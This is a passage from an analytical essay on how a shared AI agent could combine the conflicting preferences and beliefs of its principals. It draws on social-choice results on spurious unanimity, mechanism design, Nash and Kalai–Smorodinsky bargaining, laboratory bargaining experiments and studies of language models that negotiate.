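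With equal weights, the robot gives red a probability of 50% and splits the cake. But averaging has a drawback, as Dai's example of the locked safe showed.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) let more agreements count. They accept trade based on different tastes because "tastes cannot be wrong", whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one trader is mistaken. Their no-betting condition requires that everyone prefer the option given their own beliefs, and that there be at least one belief under which everyone would prefer it if they all shared that belief.

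Suppose the robot can try a new recipe before splitting the cake. Each half will be worth 25 if the recipe works and 19 if it fails, compared with 20 for the usual recipe. Alice thinks the new recipe has a 90% chance of working, so she expects 24.4. Bob thinks it has a 30% chance, so he expects 20.8. The restricted condition doesn't apply because they disagree about the chances, but the no-betting condition does, because any shared probability above 1/6 would make both want to try the recipe.

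Nobody has to find the shared belief plausible. In the bridge example, suppose that the people who want to end the old way of life would also welcome a little convenience. Everyone would then still want the bridge if they were all sure that no invasion would follow. Their agreement therefore meets the no-betting condition, even though half the country may think an invasion almost certain.

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) consider only the beliefs people hold and weighted averages of those beliefs. They call an allocation belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every one of these beliefs, and belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under every one. For Alice and Bob, the relevant probabilities of red run from 10% to 90%, and the bet is inefficient at every probability in that range. At 90%, for example, the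 bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, but a lottery that gives Alice the whole cake four times out of five and otherwise splits it would be worth 28 to her and 4 to him.

An early presentation by Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrates the problem with a wager between two economists about a pillow. Each was 90% sure that the other was wrong about its filling, and they bet $100. Settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open, and they split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expected to gain $55, but together they were certain to lose $50. An AI can recognise such a loss without knowing who is right. But the belief-neutral criterion often doesn't rank the options. The even split and giving Alice everything are both belief-neutral efficient, so the robot would still need a bargaining solution to choose between them.

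*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends relative utilitarianism to people with different beliefs by averaging those beliefs with equal weights. The resulting rule always gives a ranking. One of its six axioms concerns a member who was indifferent between all options and then acquires preferences. If the group was indifferent between two options, it should now adopt that member's preference between them, provided that the member's new belief and the group's old one assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of both options. Another axiom prevents an option from affecting how the group ranks the rest if everyone finds some remaining option equally good.

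With utilities rescaled from 0 to 1, the even split is worth 2/3 to each owner, for a total of 4/3, and the bet is worth a total of 1. In Brandl's own example, two people are each 90% sure of opposite outcomes, so each expects 0.9 from a gamble. A safe option is worth 0.9 to one and 0.8 to the other. With averaged beliefs, the gamble is worth only 0.5 to each, so the rule chooses the safe option. The rule also gives Mira three quarters of the night whether or not the software update arrives. But it gives a careless guess as much weight as an expert's forecast, because its axioms treat everyone alike.

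People who share the same beliefs may still bet with one another. According to standard theory, people who agree on the probabilities and dislike risk should insure one another when the total to be divided is fixed. In *Betting under Common Beliefs*, Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026) add one person who shares these beliefs but distorts the probabilities when evaluating gambles, for example by giving too much weight to a small chance of a large win. Pareto-optimal allocations can then include bets. Whether an AI should carry out such a bet depends on whether the distortion is a preference or a mistake.

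### Agreement that shared information would reverse

Even when people agree on the probabilities, they can all be wrong. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Both know that few of the balls are white, say 10%. Each then estimates the probability that the two of them drew an even number of white balls, meaning zero or two.

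Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so they answer 10%. Someone who drew a black ball answers 90%. If both answer 10%, each must have drawn a white ball, and the number is certainly even.

Now suppose that an AI could accept a gamble on their behalf that pays both of them if the number is even. They have the same tastes, both put the probability of an even number at 10%, and both tell the AI to refuse. Under the restricted condition, the AI should respect their agreement. The same is true under the no-betting condition, since the belief they share makes refusal best for both. The belief-neutral criterion and Brandl's rule also favour refusing, because every average of 10% and 10% is 10%. Yet the AI can infer from the two answers that the gamble is certain to pay.

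Economists call this problem complementary ignorance, because each person lacks what the other knows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the restricted Pareto condition, because it can force a group to contradict the preference all its members would have if they pooled their private information. The paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool the information for them.

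If the two people in the urn problem heard each other's answers, both would become certain that the number was even, and the AI could then safely follow their agreement. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of such exchanges is enough in every case. A shared AI could shorten the process by passing on what each principal has seen, if they allow it.

*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends Aumann's theorem to weaker forms of common knowledge and finds that people with a common prior still cannot disagree substantially. If Alice and Bob remain at 90% and 10% after a long, open conversation, they probably started from different priors, or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

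### When beliefs are ranges

People rarely have exact probabilities, and the impossibility can disappear when their beliefs are vaguer. In a common model, each person has a set of plausible probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that a group can then respect every agreement without ignoring anybody, as long as the members' sets overlap. If Alice thinks the chance of red is between 50% and 90% and Bob thinks it is between 10% and 60%, the group can use the probabilities from 50% to 60%.

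This solution can fail when beliefs differ only slightly. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) models people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. A less plausible probability counts against an option only if the option does much worse under it. Nakamura proves that any group that respects every agreement must give someone no weight unless there is a probability that everybody finds most plausible. If Alice's most plausible figure is 55% and Bob's is 54%, such a group must give one of them no weight, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

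Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found a problem even when everyone has the same set of beliefs. They study people whose beliefs are too vague for them to rank two options. Under their principle, if no member judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. This seems a modest way to respect people's doubts.

In their example, a reform is worth 30 to a politician, Ann, in one state of the world and −70 in the other, while for her rival the numbers are reversed. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Both politicians think the probability of the first state is between 20% and 80%. Ann would expect 10 from the reform if the probability were 80%, and her rival would expect 10 if it were 20%. Neither can therefore conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so the principle forbids the group to conclude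 it. But the reform gives them an average of −20 in either state.

Ann and her rival have identical beliefs, but their agreement is still spurious because her doubt comes from one end of the shared range and her rival's comes from the other. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group which follows the principle can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people all hold the same exact probabilities. Otherwise, one person's tastes decide everything. To avoid this, they apply the principle only where tastes don't conflict. For each combination of its members' plausible beliefs, the group must then keep some weighted average of those beliefs.

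The difficulty depends on uncertainty about the world. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), people know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. There, the same principle requires the group to keep a weighted sum for every combination of the utility functions its members consider possible, and it doesn't produce a dictator.

### Betting on one's own beliefs

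One argument that Alice and Bob are entitled to their bet is that the cake is theirs. The robot has no special knowledge of the cake's colour, and if it refuses the bet because it thinks there is a 50% chance of red, it is acting on a belief that neither owner holds. Brunnermeier and colleagues themselves warn that a planner "cannot liberally overturn revealed beliefs".

Refusing to carry out such an agreement can also lead to a worse outcome for the owners. In the earlier case, Alice and Bob were each 80% sure of winning a scramble for the cake, so both would reject an even split, but they would accept the bet. On any shared probability, the scramble is worth no more in total than the bet, and fighting may damage the cake. An AI that refused to carry out spurious agreements would then have to talk them out of a preference for fighting that is just as spurious.

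A broader right to act on one's own beliefs is harder to defend. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, considers the principle that a group should defer to a person whenever only that person's outcomes are at stake. People with different beliefs may disagree about whose outcomes are at stake. Suppose a delivery will arrive on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Alice gives these days probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, and Bob gives them ¼, ¼ and ½. Under the first plan, both win a prize if the delivery arrives on Monday, only Alice wins on Tuesday, and neither wins on Wednesday. Under the second, neither wins on Monday, only Bob wins on Tuesday, and both win on Wednesday.

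Alice believes Bob has an even chance of a prize under either plan, while her own chance is ¾ under the first and ¼ under the second. She concludes that the decision is hers and chooses the first. Bob reasons the same way, concludes that the decision is his, and chooses the second. The group can't defer to both. Mori proposes that the group defer only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Under this rule, the group's belief must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs, as it was under the restricted Pareto condition.

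The opposing position starts from what Alice wants. She wants cake, and she values the bet only as a way to get it. If the cake is green, the bet is a bad way to do that, and her mistaken confidence in red gives her no reason to prefer having none to having half. A moral error theorist can accept this argument because it assumes no moral facts. It relies only on Alice's own aim and an ordinary fact about the colour of the cake.

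However, this objection doesn't show that the robot should refuse the bet. Whatever the colour turns out to be, the bet serves one owner's aims and defeats the other's. To reject it on behalf of the loser, the robot must either weigh the loss against the winner's gain or insist that nobody lose, and neither owner's initial preferences require it to do so. Calling the agreement spurious removes one argument for the bet, but the even split still needs an argument of its own.

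The first position also has a version that an error theorist can accept. If "entitled" means that others morally ought to let Alice and Bob bet, the error theorist must reject the claim that they are entitled to. But both want the bet and would authorise the robot to carry it out, which gives them a practical reason to sign the contract. The loser's reason to uphold the contract disappears when the cake arrives, so the bet depends on enforcement. A principal who dislikes profiting from other people's mistakes, or who expects to regret such contracts, has a reason to ask for an AI that refuses them.

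The AI could therefore tell Alice and Bob that no shared probability makes the bet good for both, pass on any evidence they are willing to share, and ask whether they still want it. Each might say yes, believing that the other is wrong. Agreeing on a general policy on bets in advance may not help either, because people can agree on a procedure for conflicting reasons. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, describe supporters and opponents of an amendment who all favour a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it. Principals might likewise all approve a policy of betting because each expects to win.

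## Reported preferences and experiments with people and language models

So far the AI has known Mira's and Tom's utility functions. In practice it would have to ask for them, and both people have reasons to lie. Suppose Tom says every extra hour is worth the same to him, so his utility appears to be 1 − *x*. The Nash solution then divides the night evenly, and his true utility rises from 0.577 to √0.5, or 0.707. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same lie raises his utility from 0.618 to 0.707. He could also invent a fallback. If he convinced the AI that he owned a workstation able to do 30% of a night's work, the Nash solution would give him 62% of the night.

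Tom gains nothing by exaggerating further. If he claimed the utility function (1 − *x*)², which makes each hour worth more than the one before, the AI would conclude that he likes gambles and toss a coin for the whole night, which is worth only 0.5 to him. But Mira gains from a mild version of this lie if Tom is honest. By claiming the utility function *x*^1.5, she raises her share from 0.667 to 0.75.

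If both report a value proportional to their hours, neither can do better by reporting some other power of their hours. The AI then divides the night evenly, and the outcome no longer depends on Tom's diminishing returns.

### What honest reports cost

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) works through a small example of the same problem. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to them, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value, thinks the other's two values are equally likely, and cares only about expected profit. The seller is "eager" at $0 and the buyer is "eager" at $100; otherwise, they are "reluctant". A trade can benefit both unless both are reluctant.

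Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller for their values and sets the price halfway between them. An eager seller who tells the truth gets $50 from an eager buyer and $10 from a reluctant one, for an expected profit of $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, a reluctant buyer won't buy but an eager one pays $90, for an expected profit of $45. The seller therefore expects to earn more by lying if the buyer is honest.

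The mediator can make honesty worthwhile by sometimes refusing a trade when somebody claims to be reluctant. In the plan that loses the fewest trades, two eager people trade at $50. If only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager person a profit of $20 and the reluctant one nothing. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether they claim to be eager or reluctant, so they have no reason to lie. But the mediator misses a beneficial trade one time in twelve, which lowers the total expected gain from $35 to $33.33.

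The revelation principle implies that a cleverer procedure can't avoid this loss. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several researchers, including Myerson, independently extended it. For any procedure and any equilibrium in which people misreport their values, a mediator could ask everyone for their true values, work out what each would have said in the original procedure, and carry out the result. Nobody would then gain by lying, because the mediator already makes every profitable false claim on their behalf. A plan that gives people no reason to lie can therefore achieve anything that haggling or an auction can. The halfway price has an equilibrium in which eager people claim to be reluctant 60% of the time, and the total expected gain in that equilibrium is only $20.

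In 1983, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general result for values that can lie anywhere in a range. Suppose the buyer's and seller's ranges overlap and their values are independent. If either may refuse to take part and no outsider adds money, no procedure can complete every beneficial trade and only those. In the standard example, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. The best procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, which loses about 16% of the possible gain.

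The size of the loss depends on who owns what at the start. In Myerson's first example, suppose the person with a value of $20 or $100 owns the object and the person with a value of $0 or $80 wants to buy it. The mediator can propose a price of $50. Both accept exactly when a trade would benefit them, so nothing is lost. So changing the fallback can change both how much of the gain an AI can secure and how it divides that gain.

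An AI that used such a plan would have to keep the reports confidential. If an eager seller learned that the buyer was eager too, the seller could claim a value of $80 and have a 5/6 chance of getting $80, which is better than a certain $50. The AI would also have to follow the plan when it required abandoning a trade that both reports showed to be worthwhile. If the AI always completed such trades, the buyer and seller would again have an incentive to lie.

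### Nash solutions for private information

The plan with the fewest lost trades gives a reluctant person nothing. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) generalises the Nash solution to cases like this. One of his three axioms is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and another concerns the case where a random draw decides who can dictate the terms.

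In the sale, the generalised solution has the same outcome as tossing a coin to decide who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller who won the toss would ask for $100 and a buyer who won would offer $0, whatever their own values. Two eager people therefore always trade, at an average price of $50. If only one is eager, they trade half the time and the reluctant person gets the entire gain. The table gives expected profits in dollars.

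| Plan | Eager person | Reluctant person | Both people together, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway price, if everyone were honest | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Halfway price, when eager people lie 60% of the time | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Fewest lost trades | 33.33 | 0 | 33.33 |
| Generalised Nash solution | 25 | 5 | 30 |

The generalised Nash solution gives reluctant people what they would get if everyone were honest and traded at the halfway price. Preventing lies lowers the payoffs only of eager people, who are the ones tempted to lie. Someone who doesn't yet know their own value would prefer the plan with the fewest lost trades, which is worth $16.67 to them on average, compared with $15 under the generalised Nash solution. Someone who already knows they are reluctant would prefer the generalised Nash solution. So the buyer and seller might agree on a plan more easily before they learn what the object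 is worth to them.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another extension in 1972. They treat every possible version of a person as a party to the bargain and raise that version's gain to the power of its probability. Treutlein sets out their axioms, which include counterparts of Nash's and two new ones. The first new axiom requires that splitting one version into two identical ones, with the same total probability, changes nothing. The second requires that if two bargaining problems differ only in their probabilities and have the same solution, any mixture of those probabilities must also have that solution.

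To apply this product to the shared agent, suppose the AI knows Mira's utility function but thinks Tom's is equally likely to be √(1 − *x*) or 1 − *x*. It considers only plans under which neither version of Tom would gain by pretending to be the other. Among these, the best plan offers Tom a choice between 30% of the night for certain and a 55% chance of the whole night. If Tom has diminishing returns, both options give him a utility of about 0.549, and he can take the certain one. If every hour is worth the same to him, he prefers the gamble.

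If the AI had known Tom's utility function, he would have got 0.577 with diminishing returns and 0.5 without them. An honest Tom with diminishing returns therefore loses a little because he might have been lying. Unlike in the sale, every outcome is Pareto-optimal given Tom's true preferences, so nothing is wasted. But the terms depend on the probability the AI assigns to each version of Tom, and Mira and Tom could disagree about that too.

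### How people bargain in the laboratory

People often don't reach the agreements that bargaining theory predicts, even when they know what is at stake. In 1982, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one person and $5 for the other. If a pair failed to agree, neither person got anything.

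The lottery removes the effect of attitudes to risk. Each person either wins their prize or gets nothing, so their expected utility is proportional to their number of tickets. The Nash solution therefore gives each person 50 tickets. So does any other rule that is symmetric, Pareto-optimal and scale-invariant, because changing the size of a prize only changes the unit of its owner's utility.

Roth and Murnighan varied what the bargainers knew about each other's prizes. When the person with the $5 prize didn't know the other prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. When that person knew both prizes, many agreements moved towards 80 tickets for them and 20 for the other person, which gives each an expected $4. Roth and Michael Malouf had found a similar tendency towards equal expected money in 1979. People evidently compare their gains with other people's, and money is an obvious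 scale for the comparison. An AI that told Mira and Tom how much each had at stake could therefore change which divisions they would accept.

Fallbacks also matter less to people than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain over a sum of money against changing opponents. They randomly drew different fallback payments for the two bargainers, who both knew the amounts. In theory, if both care only about expected money, an extra dollar of fallback should bring a bargainer an extra 50 cents. People responded about half as much as predicted to their own fallback and to their opponent's.

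This was true whether they made formal demands or bargained freely, and it persisted in later rounds. Anbarci and Feltovich prove that standard expected-utility models cannot explain the result, even if they allow for risk aversion, but a simple model in which bargainers care about other people's payoffs can explain it.

If Mira and Tom bargained like this, her workstation would raise her share by about 5 percentage points instead of 10. In the earlier example, its price was worth 5% of the night to her, so she would only break even. An AI that applied the Nash solution exactly would give her a stronger reason to buy equipment she wouldn't use than haggling with Tom would.

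### Which compromises people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to judge compromises between others rather than bargain for themselves. Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waiting or travel times, lengthen lives, or reduce the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, the groups' savings per visit were as follows.

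| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, and the third has the largest product. The main test used 18 scenarios in which the sum and product rules led to different choices, with 216 responses in each of four conditions. Without a chart, 54% of responses matched the product rule and 17% matched the sum rule. Random choices would have matched each rule a third of the time.

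One chart showed each proposal as an area equal to the sum of its benefits, and another showed it as a volume equal to their product. The area chart should have favoured the sum, yet 76% of responses from people who saw it matched the product, compared with 67% for the volume chart and 73% for both charts together. The product also matched responses better than a rule based only on the worst-off group, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality, except at penalty settings where the two rules always agreed.

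In practice the two rules usually recommend the same option. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing data sets. The rules disagreed in about 1.5% of cases from a collection of moral dilemmas with weighted values, and 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine, a survey about how self-driving cars should behave in accidents.

The experiment supports a preference for products over sums, but it tests only part of the Nash solution. The scenarios gave every group's benefit in the same unit, so participants could compare the groups directly, and scale invariance was not tested. They also did not describe what would happen if the groups failed to agree. All the participants were adults in the United States, and none stood to gain or lose from the proposals.

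These answers are good evidence about which compromises uninvolved people would accept from an AI, but they don't give the losing side a reason to accept those compromises. In the scenario above, choosing the third proposal over the second costs groups B and C $50 each per visit and saves group A $50. A member of group B can know that most observers prefer the third proposal and still ask why group A's $50 should matter more than the $100 that groups B and C lose together. Whether acceptance could itself justify a rule is a separate question.

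Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models. The best, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios, when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 picked it more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Smaller models performed closer to chance. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would choose.

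### Language models that predict and negotiate

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well language models predict what people do when they bargain. They compared 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions. Each pair contained a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version with further training, typically to give answers that people approve of. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the available choices, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, and correlated this with what people did.

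The bargaining data came from an alternating-offers game like Rubinstein's, in which money lost value with each round. The base model predicted people's decisions better than the aligned model in 75 pairs and worse in 4. Across four kinds of repeated game, including price negotiations, base models were more accurate in 213 comparisons and aligned models in 22. The result held when both models received identical prompts.

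The aligned models did better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in the first round of repeated games, before the players had a history. Their predictions in one-shot games were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. (This is different from the Nash bargaining solution.) Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training pushes predictions towards behaviour that people endorse, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop over several rounds. An AI might therefore do better to consult a base model when forecasting how Mira and Tom's own negotiations would end, perhaps to estimate what each would get by bargaining.

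*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, by Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), trains a diffusion model on past negotiations but steers it away from copying them. The model turns random noise into a proposed division step by step. In the last steps, a correction pushes the proposal towards the Nash solution and away from any division that leaves someone below their fallback.

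The system gave everyone at least their fallback in every test. On artificial problems, it scored 99.45% on a measure of closeness to the Nash solution. On two collections of human negotiations, it scored 54% and 89%, 20 to 60 percentage points higher than generators without the correction.

Singh and colleagues treat the gap between human agreements and the Nash solution as a set of biases to correct. Some of the gap surely does reflect bias, since people who stop bargaining early can miss deals that would benefit both. But when people divide lottery tickets 80–20 to equalise their expected money, the division is Pareto-optimal. Calling their agreement a mistake assumes that the Nash solution is the right standard. Data on what people do can't establish that, even if a model predicts their behaviour accurately.

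In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, to negotiate. The model discussed 1,100 invented dilemmas with a frozen copy of itself. The two copies received opposing aims, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. In one test case, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One side had to protect the client's confidentiality and the other to seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards a voluntary confession to the authorities.

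Another language model decided whether the two sides had agreed within seven rounds and scored the final answer from 0 to 5, with 0 for failure to agree. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. In tests with some randomness in the answers, a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts to the original model's in 63% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent.

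The reward measured "Collective Agency", a single standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than how well the agreement served either side's own aim. A negotiator trained this way is rewarded for a high-scoring agreement even if its own side gives up a great deal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well solutions satisfy both sides. Tom would want to see that measurement before letting such a model negotiate for him.

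### Nash products inside a training run

Some training methods use the Nash solution to combine objectives within a single model. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study models that are repeatedly trained on a selection of their own outputs. If the selection is always based on the same reward function, the outputs tend to become nearly identical. The paper considers choosing between two reward functions at random, using the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*.

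If the two functions favour sufficiently different outputs, then under certain conditions the model settles into a mixture in which a share of outputs close to *q* is the kind the first function favours. In an experiment with small images, variety on a scale from 0 to about 2.3 was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted ones and 1.69 with five.

Falahati and colleagues prove that this mixture is a weighted Nash solution. Let *α* be the share of outputs that the first reward function favours. Each function's fallback is its score if every output were the kind the other function favours. The first function's gain over its fallback is then proportional to *α*, and the second's to 1 − *α*. If these gains are raised to the powers *q* and 1 − *q*, their product is largest when *α* = *q*.

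The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that *q* is fair. The developer chooses how often to use each reward function, and that frequency becomes the exponent. A developer who used the first function 90% of the time would also reach a weighted Nash solution, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1.

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine existing ways to train language models on several objectives, in this case answering mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of them, Nash-MTL, treats each training step as a bargain. It searches for the update that maximises the product of the objectives' estimated improvements, and its fallback is to leave the model unchanged.

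With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. Seven of the eight other methods did the same, and the eighth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, and only a plain weighted sum sacrificed one objective for the others. Nash-MTL applies the Nash product to the estimated effects of one training step at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that every objective will improve by the end of training.

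Accuracy and brevity are also not principals. They have no interests, they can't lie about their utilities or leave the negotiation, and a developer can sacrifice either without wronging it. The comparison with bargaining is closer when each objective represents a person or firm. If two companies train a model together and each supplies a reward function, each company's real fallback is whatever it could do without the other, such as training a smaller model alone. The fallback in Falahati and colleagues' theorem is a shared model trained only on the other company's reward function, which neither company would have to accept.

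## Principals who favour different rules

If neither principal has a fallback, Mira gets 0.667 of the night under the Nash solution and 0.618 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a difference of 29 minutes in a ten-hour night. Mira therefore has a reason to argue for the former and Tom for the latter, and each can support the choice with a respectable axiom.

The economist Barry Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls a real dispute of this kind. Nalebuff's company was negotiating with a firm 2,000 times its size, which could buy ingredients so cheaply that working together would save $5 million. The larger firm asked for $4 million of this. A dollar mattered less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much utility. Nalebuff's side replied that a firm that cared so little about money could easily give up $4 million. Both sides would then be making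 similar sacrifices, measured from the best result each could hope for. (The larger firm eventually bought the company.)

Experiments don't settle which argument people find more natural. Nydegger and Owen's participants came closer to equal sacrifices in 1974, while eight of the nine agreements that Roth and Malouf reported for one game in 1979 were at or near equal gains.

Nalebuff looks for rules that give the same answer whether people measure gains from the fallback or sacrifices from their ideals. Nash's rule fails this test. Suppose Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli, of which Abe wants only two thirds. Nash's axioms give each half a serving if they measure gains, but give Abe a third and Bea two thirds if they measure sacrifices. Nalebuff shows that, under a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, every efficient rule that passes the test lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky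 solution and relative utilitarianism. For Mira and Tom, that still allows any share from 0.618 to 0.75.

### A game in which people propose rules

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, modelled such disputes as a game. Each party proposes a rule and demands the utility it would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the game removes every option that gives either party more than they demanded. Both rules are then applied to the remaining options, and the process repeats.

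Suppose Mira proposes the Nash solution and Tom proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. She demands a utility of 0.667 and he demands 0.618. Both demands can't be met, because giving her two thirds of the night leaves him a utility of only 0.577. After the first removal, the Nash solution is still available, so Mira's demand stays the same. But Tom's rule depends on the most that each person could get. His maximum has fallen from 1 to 0.618, while hers has fallen only to 0.667, so his rule now gives her 0.644 of the night. In the next two rounds it gives her 0.656 and 0.661, and her share keeps rising towards two thirds.

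Tom therefore gains nothing by proposing his favourite rule against Mira's. If both had proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Mira could have raised her share from 0.618 to 0.667 by switching to Nash's. Van Damme proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both parties propose it, neither can do better by proposing another.

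The result depends on which rules the game allows. Each rule must be Pareto-optimal, scale-invariant and symmetric, and must give a party a better outcome when the opponent becomes more averse to risk. Without these limits, Tom could propose a rule that always gives him the whole night. He would then demand a utility of 1 in every round, and the two parties' demands would never become compatible.

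The way the game handles conflicts matters even more. It removes each person's most ambitious options, and Nash's rule ignores such removals because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tom loses the 29 minutes because his rule violates that axiom. Someone who rejects the axiom has little reason to accept the game. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* also shows that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace independence, which slightly strengthens Mira's case.

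Other games lead to other rules. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Chun modified van Damme's game in 1988 so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal. Naeve-Steinweg changed Chun's game in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997) so that only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium. Trockel's *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002) arrives at Nash's rule again with a game that allows every bargaining solution and any number of parties.

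Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (2014) derives both rules from one procedure, in which people can revise their claims or insist on them in a final offer. The outcome is the Nash solution if the procedure allows no revisions and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if it allows all of them. A developer who chose one of these versions for a shared AI would in effect be choosing the rule.

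### A second round over the disputed stretch

Mira and Tom agree about most of the night, because both rules give her at least 0.618 of it and him at least a third. They could accept those shares and bargain only over the rest.

Suppose that if this second round fails, each principal gets the utility they would have had under the other's rule. Mira's fallback is then 0.618 and Tom's is 0.577. The Nash solution maximises (*x* − 0.618)(√(1 − *x*) − 0.577), which gives Mira 0.643 of the night. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her nearly the same share, with a difference of about a tenth of a second in a ten-hour night.

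The rules give nearly the same result because the frontier is almost straight over such a short stretch. If it were perfectly straight, any symmetric, scale-invariant and Pareto-optimal rule would pick the midpoint between the two proposals. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure that also improves the fallback at each stage, until the fallback reaches the Pareto frontier.

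However, someone had to choose what happens if the second round fails. The table shows Mira's share under five possibilities.

| If the second round fails | Fallback (Mira, Tom) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets the worse proposal for them | (0.618, 0.577) | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| A coin decides between the proposals | (0.642, 0.598) | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Nobody uses the agent, and nobody may get more than they first demanded | (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.644 |
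| Mira's proposal stands | (0.667, 0.577) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Tom's proposal stands | (0.618, 0.618) | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The choice of fallback can decide which rule prevails. If nobody uses the agent after a failure, the second round is the same as the second stage of van Damme's game, and further rounds lead to Mira's rule.

A second round also encourages people to make more extreme proposals in the first. If Mira proposed relative utilitarianism, which gives her 0.75, the second round would give her 0.686 instead of 0.643. Tom has the same incentive. If each proposed a rule that gave the proposer the whole night, the worse proposal for each would be worth nothing, and they would face the original problem again with the original disagreement.

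*The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) studies a procedure for handling extreme proposals. The midpoint between the outcomes of the two proposed rules becomes the new fallback, both rules are applied again from there, and the process repeats. Each party's best strategy, whatever the other proposes, is to propose a rule that gives them everything. If Mira and Tom both do this, the fallback moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.625, 0.604), and reaches the frontier where Mira has 0.630 of the night. This outcome is called the discrete Raiffa solution.

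The prospect of another round can also cause delay. In *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, Dekel (1990) studies a two-period model in which both sides make offers at once. If both sides are patient enough, the efficient outcomes conflict with forward induction, the principle that people should interpret earlier moves as rational choices. In the model, principals send agents who have little freedom to change their instructions, and AI negotiators could be in the same position.

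### Whether the regress ends

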